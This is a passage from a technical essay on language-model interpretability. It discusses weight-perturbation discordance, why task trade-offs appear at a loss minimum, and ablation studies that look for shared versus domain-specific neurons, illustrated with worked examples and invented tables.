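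Dufour and colleagues made this comparison on one network and one task, with less noise than Gan and Isola used to measure discordance. They do not rule out real structure around the weights, and they tested no language model with more than 8 billion weights. Gan and Isola also report that the best copy of a 1.5-billion-weight network, without voting, did substantially better than the original on mathematics tests. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař searched for good copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A search limited to fewer directions beat a broader one in two of four test windows and lost in the other two. Good copies may be common but hard to identify from a short test.

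### The positive manifold and its local counterpart

Spectral discordance is based on correlations between tests, as the positive manifold is, but it measures them across slightly altered copies of one network instead of across different networks. If we ignore the conversion of scores to percentiles, Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 would be a discordance of 0.27. A high score on one test therefore predicts high scores on the others across different networks, but predicts very little across the copies of one large network.

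Both results can be true, because released models differ in size, training data and budget, while copies of one network share all three. Gan and Isola add that pretraining combines many tasks into one loss, so the combined loss can be flat around the trained weights while the losses on individual tasks rise and fall steeply.

Elementary calculus takes this further, although the argument that follows is an inference and not a result from their paper. Imagine a network with only two weights, *x* and *y*, and two tasks with these losses:

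task A: (*x* − 10)² + (*y* − 1)²

task B: (*x* − 10)² + (*y* + 1)².

Both tasks need *x* to be 10, but they need different values of *y*. Starting at (0, 0), training on the sum of the two losses moves straight along *x* and stops at (10, 0).

| Network | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, (0, 0) | 101 | 101 |
| Half trained, (5, 0) | 26 | 26 |
| Fully trained, (10, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Fully trained, then *y* raised by 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
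| Fully trained, then *y* lowered by 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.81 |

Performance on the tasks is perfectly correlated across the first three networks, with *x* as the general direction. Small variations of the fully trained network include only specialists, because training has already made the improvements that the tasks share, and the remaining changes help one task at the expense of another.

### Why gains and losses cancel

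The same holds for any number of weights and tasks. Let the training loss be a weighted sum of task losses,

*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*L*ₘ,

with every *w* positive. The gradient of a loss, written ∇*L*, is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight increases. At a minimum of *L*, its gradient is zero, so the weighted task gradients cancel:

*w*₁∇*L*₁ + … + *w*ₘ∇*L*ₘ = 0.

For a small step ε, each task's loss changes by approximately ∇*L*ⱼ · ε. Taking the dot product of the equation above with ε shows that the weighted changes also add up to about zero, so a step that lowers the loss on one task must raise it on at least one other. This first-order result ignores the curvature of the losses and becomes exact only as the step shrinks.

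The argument also roughly predicts the discordance. When the steps are random, the correlation between the changes on two tasks equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients. If all *M* gradients are equally long and have equal weights, the cancellation forces the average correlation to −1/(*M* − 1), the lowest possible, which gives the maximum discordance of *M*/(*M* − 1). The correlation is −1 with two tasks but averages only about −0.001 with a thousand, and seven tasks picked at random from that thousand would typically have a discordance close to 1. Pretraining covers a huge number of tasks, so the argument predicts rankings that are closer to unrelated than opposed, which is roughly what Gan and Isola describe.

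### What the argument leaves unexplained

Gan and Isola's seven tests measure something different from the training loss. Gains and losses cancel over the training text as a whole, so a step could improve all seven tests while making the network worse at song lyrics or recipes that nobody tests. The networks had also gone through post-training, which moves the weights away from the minimum of the pretraining loss. And a test score depends on details such as answer format that may have little to do with the loss on similar text.

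The noise may also have been too large for a first-order argument. Dufour and colleagues tested how well a first-order calculation predicted the changes that noise made to OLMo's preferred next tokens. It predicted 90% of them when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, but 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured discordance at 0.005. They used different networks, but curvature probably mattered a good deal there too.

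The cancellation also does not explain why discordance grows with network size, since it applies to a small network at its minimum as much as to a large one. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, if anything, that the trade-offs should shrink as networks grow. It proves that a network with the lowest possible loss on an equal mixture of tasks also matches the best specialist on each task. No task's loss can then go any lower, so every task's gradient is zero and there are no trade-offs. Larger networks should come closer to this ideal. Smaller trade-offs need not lower the discordance, however, because a correlation does not depend on the size of the gains and losses.

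Discordance may grow with network size because noise does general damage to small networks. On GSM8K, none of the smallest network's copies matched the original. If some copies were damaged more than others, those copies would tend to do badly on every task, which would produce positive correlations and low discordance. Large networks would suffer less of this general damage, so the differences between their copies would come mostly from trade-offs and luck. Researchers could test this by adding less noise to small networks, so that they lost no more accuracy than large ones. If discordance then stopped rising with size, the damage would be the likely cause.

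Researchers could test the first-order argument itself on copies of a network saved partway through training. In the two-weight example, the changes in the two losses after small random steps from the half-trained network have a correlation of 0.92, because a larger *x* still lowers both losses. The discordance is 0.08 at that point and 2 at the end of training. In a real network, discordance should also rise as training approaches the minimum.

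Even with a discordance of 1, a single step could still improve all seven tasks. If the seven gradients are equally long and at right angles to one another, a step that combines them improves each task about 38% (1/√7) as much as a step of the same length for that task alone. Random noise would rarely produce such a step, but training on all seven tasks would. The step would not improve an eighth task whose gradient was at right angles to the other seven, so the developer would have made seven separate improvements at once, as in Epoch AI's contingent world.

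## What breaks when parts of a network are switched off

Ablation can show which part of a network does what, unlike random changes to the weights, such as Gan and Isola's, which alter every part at once. A researcher switches off one part, gives the network the same tests as before and records how far each score falls. Repeating this for many parts produces a table of the drop in each task's score for each part. The method resembles the study of patients with brain injuries, except that the researcher chooses the injury and can undo it.

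A table like this gives direct evidence for or against the mechanistic claim, which is that a network relies heavily on one shared mechanism for most tasks. The numbers in the two tables below are invented. Each is how many percentage points the score falls when a researcher switches off one of four equally large parts. In the first network, part A is a shared mechanism.

| Part switched off | Arithmetic | Grammar | Physics | Social |
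|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 38 | 40 | 39 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The second network has a separate module for each kind of task.

| Part switched off | Arithmetic | Grammar | Physics | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 39 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 41 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 38 |

A real network could combine the two patterns, with one part that matters somewhat for every task and others that each matter a lot for one kind of task.

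The results also depend on how researchers switch a unit off. Each unit passes on a number, its activation, which they can replace with zero, with the unit's average, or with its value on a different input. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that zero is often the worst choice. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 9 and 11, the variation within that range carries almost no information, and the later layers have adapted to a value near 10. Setting the activation to 10 would do little harm, but setting it to zero could ruin every answer.

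### Six models and 46 tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) presents a large table of this kind, built using six openly available models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks cover four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9).

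Each question has two versions that differ slightly and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To find the neurons that matter for a task, the researchers score each neuron by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two versions by the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with that activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original and 1 on the altered version, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the preference, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. They keep the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

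They then test those neurons on a different task. For example, while the model works on a logic problem, they set the neurons that mattered for addition to the activations those neurons would have on an altered version of the problem. If the model relies on these neurons for logic, it should move towards the wrong answer. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains | Ratio |
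|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 44.3 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 | 10.3 |

This looks much more like the second invented table than the first. All six models showed the pattern, although the difference for social reasoning alone was not statistically significant.

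The overall ratio of 10.3 depends heavily on formal reasoning. The 46 tasks form 46 × 45 = 2,070 ordered pairs, of which 580 are within a domain. Formal reasoning's 20 tasks account for 20 × 19 = 380 of those, or about two-thirds. If each domain counts equally, the averages are 19.1 and 2.4 points, and the ratio is about 8.

Some tasks are also near-copies of others. The formal domain includes the same kind of addition written in symbols and in words. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". Damage that spreads between such tasks is weak evidence of a module for a whole domain.

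The researchers also compared the lists of critical neurons directly. They measured overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two lists of 2,000 neurons, that is roughly 460 shared neurons within a domain and 120 between domains. So even similar tasks did not share most of their critical neurons. Still, the 3.0% overlap between domains is about 60 times the 0.05% expected for two random lists of this size. Some of the shared neurons could belong to a general mechanism, but they could also do something much simpler, such as preparing any short answer for output.

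Similar wording does not explain the four groups very well. When an algorithm sorted the tasks by their shared neurons, its groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sorting the tasks by the similarity of their questions gave at most 0.39. Han and colleagues also repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but fails at the reasoning ones. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

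These controls compared only the questions. Many of the formal tasks have answers that end in a number, and none of the social ones do. Switching off neurons that help the model write numbers would therefore hurt both arithmetic and code, even if those neurons do none of the reasoning. GPT-2 does not rule this out, because a model that cannot find the answers would not show the pattern either way.

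### Where a general mechanism could hide

A general mechanism would probably lie among the neurons that every task uses, so it matters whether the study left these out. Han and colleagues describe no step that excludes them, and one of their plots has a separate category for shared neurons. But the paired questions still remove some of them. A neuron with an activation of 3 on both versions of a question scores (3 − 3) × 0.2 = 0, however much the model relies on it. A mechanism that detects the type of problem might have the same activations on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, in which case it would score zero and swapping in activations from the altered version would not disturb it. A general mechanism that worked on the particular numbers or people in a question could still show up.

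The search also covered only the feed-forward neurons in each layer, and only at the last token of the prompt. It did not cover attention heads, which carry information between tokens. The models had to answer immediately, so the study cannot show whether long written reasoning uses a shared mechanism.

Restricting the lists to the top 0.1% of neurons could hide a general mechanism even if it produced half of the network's performance. Suppose a network has a million neurons, and on each task half of the performance comes from 100,000 general neurons and the other half from 1,000 neurons that only that task uses. Each specialised neuron then matters 100 times as much as each general one. The top 0.1% would contain only the 1,000 specialised neurons, so the lists for different tasks would not overlap.

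The researchers tested other cut-offs on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. These averages give each domain equal weight.

| Neurons replaced | Fall within the domain | Fall in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Increasing the share of neurons replaced from 0.1% to 5% slightly more than doubled the damage within domains, but made the damage in other domains about eight times as large. The imaginary network would show this pattern as the lists began to include general neurons. Interfering with fifty times as many neurons could also produce it, whichever neurons were chosen. Measuring the damage from replacing a random 5% of the neurons would help to separate the two explanations.

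The size of the drops is also hard to interpret, because the main method not only switches neurons off but feeds them information that favours the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Setting the same neurons to their averages lowered it by 8.0 points, and setting them to zero lowered it by 6.2. With these two methods, damage was still greater within domains than between them. But the model could do most of its formal reasoning without these neurons, so they are unlikely to be the whole module.

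### Borrowing methods from brain research

In the human brain, the multiple-demand network looks more like a shared mechanism. It includes areas at the front and sides of the brain, and it becomes more active as a task gets harder, whether the task is verbal, spatial or mathematical. Neuroscientists link it to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Han and colleagues based their formal domain on this network because it responds to logic, mathematics and code. But in their models, formal-reasoning neurons had little effect on the physical and social tasks, whereas a multiple-demand network should contribute to those too. The comparison would be fairer with harder physical and social problems, because Han and colleagues used short ones and kept only those the model had answered correctly.

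In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for equivalents of the brain's networks with a localizer, a standard neuroscience method that compares activity in two conditions and selects the places where it differs most. To find language units, they gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences.

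They then switched off these units in ten models. Removing 0.125% of units caused a large drop in language test scores, while removing the same number of random units had very little effect. With 1% of its language units removed, Llama-3.1-8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of", whereas with 1% of random units removed, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

A network that writes nonsense cannot explain physics either, so units like these could be necessary for every task given in words. Yet switching off the language neurons in the study by Han and colleagues hardly affected other domains. The results probably differ because the two studies used different comparisons. Comparing sentences with nonsense finds units that respond to meaningful text, while comparing "the key is" with "the keys are" finds neurons that handle a detail of grammar. Whether a part looks general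 or specialised can therefore depend on the comparison used to find it.

The evidence for other networks was much weaker. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for reasoning in three of the ten models and for understanding other people's thoughts in four.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on the localizers in a follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 11 language models and 5 that also process images. They located mathematical units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and social units by comparing stories about a person's false belief with stories about an out-of-date photograph. They then set 1% of units to zero, choosing the most responsive, the least responsive or a random set.

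Removing the most responsive units did not cause significantly more damage than removing the others. On a set of competition mathematics problems, removing the *least* responsive units did the most harm. Removing the mathematical units also hurt social reasoning more than removing the social units did. A multiple-demand network would produce this result, since hard arithmetic would activate a mechanism that social reasoning also depends on. But the mathematical units mattered no more for mathematics than random units did, so the result is poor evidence that they form a general mechanism. The localizers may have failed to find the right units, especially since the social localizer used only ten stories of each kind.

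### Units shared by social and pragmatic reasoning

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used far more test material to look for a mechanism shared by two related abilities. Theory of mind is working out what other people believe, want and feel, and pragmatic reasoning is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Scores on the two correlated at 0.68 across 48 models. Correlations between benchmarks can have many causes, so the researchers also switched off theory-of-mind units in 20 models.

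Removing these units lowered scores on both abilities, and by more than removing the same number of unresponsive units did. This supports some sharing between the abilities, but the extra harm was small. Removing theory-of-mind units lowered pragmatic performance by 0.30 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, which was 0.07 more than removing unresponsive units did. By these estimates, removing unresponsive units would have caused about three-quarters of the same damage. The researchers set the units to zero, so part of the damage may be the general disruption that Hanna and colleagues warn about.

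The researchers expected switching off the units to hurt performance more on pragmatic reasoning than on basic language tests, but could not confirm this. The results also varied with the material used to find the units. Switching off units found with stories about false beliefs and economic games did more harm than the controls. Switching off units found with stories about what a speaker intended did not, although those stories should have been the closest to pragmatic reasoning.

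Removing the units also damaged entity tracking, the ability to follow which objects are where as a story changes. A reader who loses track of which box holds the keys cannot work out where someone will look for them, so the shared units may do something more basic than social reasoning. That would make them useful for a wide range of tasks, but removing them harmed performance less consistently on other tests, such as analogies. The evidence suggests that several abilities use the same component, which is a much weaker finding than a component that accounts for most of the performance on most tasks.

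### Damage without intelligence, and sharing without damage

Switching off a part that only processes the instructions could produce a row of large losses in an ablation table. To show that a part carries out the task itself, researchers need to test whether it is sufficient as well as necessary. Hanna and colleagues test this using circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections, usually at most 5% of the network, that can still perform a task when everything outside it receives misleading activations.

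Researchers found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks depended on the form of language, such as grammar, and five on facts or reasoning. Circuits from the two groups had little in common, as we would expect if each group had its own module. But circuits for different tasks in the first group also had little in common with each other, so there was no single language module.

When the researchers tested whether one task's circuit could do another task, however, circuits for the language-form tasks did better on one another's tasks than on facts and reasoning. Two circuits can therefore be partly interchangeable even though they share few components, so an overlap of 3% between two lists of neurons does not mean that the neurons do different things.

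Redundancy can also keep a shared mechanism from showing up in an ablation table. Suppose a network contains two copies of a mechanism that every task needs, and either copy is enough. Switching off one copy changes nothing, so the table has only zeros in both rows. Only switching off both at once would reveal the mechanism. A researcher who did not know where to look would have to try pairs, and a network with two million neurons has about two trillion of them. Each copy would probably involve many neurons, which would make a blind search even less practical.

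### Cutting one skill out of a general network

Another test is to try to keep one skill and discard the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this in small artificial networks and in a language model. Their artificial problem extends the odd-or-even subtasks from the earlier work on the quantization model by making some skills depend on others. In each of four simple subtasks, the network determines whether a different set of four binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. In a combined task, it does the same for all sixteen digits.

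None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it within two billion examples, but 27 of 40 learned it when the training also included the four simple subtasks. The network can solve the four subtasks and then combine the answers. Broad training can therefore be necessary for a narrow skill without giving a network any general ability. The researchers call the problem "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on text first.

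They then trained networks on two families of these odd-or-even subtasks and tried to keep only one family's skill. They removed the neurons that mattered least to that family and briefly retrained the network on its combined task. Many of the networks could still recover some of the unwanted skill. In others, which differed only in their random starting point, the two skills were separate enough for removal to work. Further training with a penalty that favoured using fewer neurons separated the skills more reliably.

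The two families of subtasks used different digits, so the answer to a subtask in one gave no information about the answer in the other, yet they often depended on the same neurons. Nothing in the training rewarded keeping them separate. Two skills can use the same neurons without either helping the other, which complicates any argument from shared neurons to shared intelligence.

Michaud and colleagues tried to preserve the language model Llama-3.2-1B's ability to predict Python code while removing feed-forward neurons and other components. They removed either the components that seemed least important for Python or a random selection, then retrained the network on Python. After a moderate amount of retraining, both versions performed equally well. They conclude that the skill does not seem to lie in an identifiable set of Python neurons. However, they used a simple method to rank the components,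 and a better one might have found such a set. They also did not measure what else the reduced networks could still do.

The result is compatible with that of Han and colleagues, who interfered with a tiny fraction of neurons and did no retraining. A few highly specialised neurons could depend on much more computation spread throughout the network. Predicting Python files is also a broader task than choosing between two answers. It requires the rules of Python, some English for the comments and some arithmetic, so the neurons involved should be harder to isolate.

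Michaud and colleagues point out that the prospects for narrow AI depend on what produces a model's generality. If it comes from a large collection of circuits for particular tasks, developers should be able to extract the relevant circuits to get a small specialist model that performs as well as the original. But a strong specialist might have to keep the model's whole algorithm if generality comes from a single unified one.

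Researchers could test whether different domains rely on separate circuits or a shared mechanism by taking copies of one large model and cutting each down to the smallest network that still matches the original's performance in one domain. If the chemistry copy needed a tenth of the network and the law copy needed a different tenth, that would be good evidence for separate circuits. If both needed the same four-fifths, a shared mechanism would be more likely. Any retraining would have to be too short for a network to learn the skill from scratch, since otherwise the copy might contain new circuits instead of the original ones.
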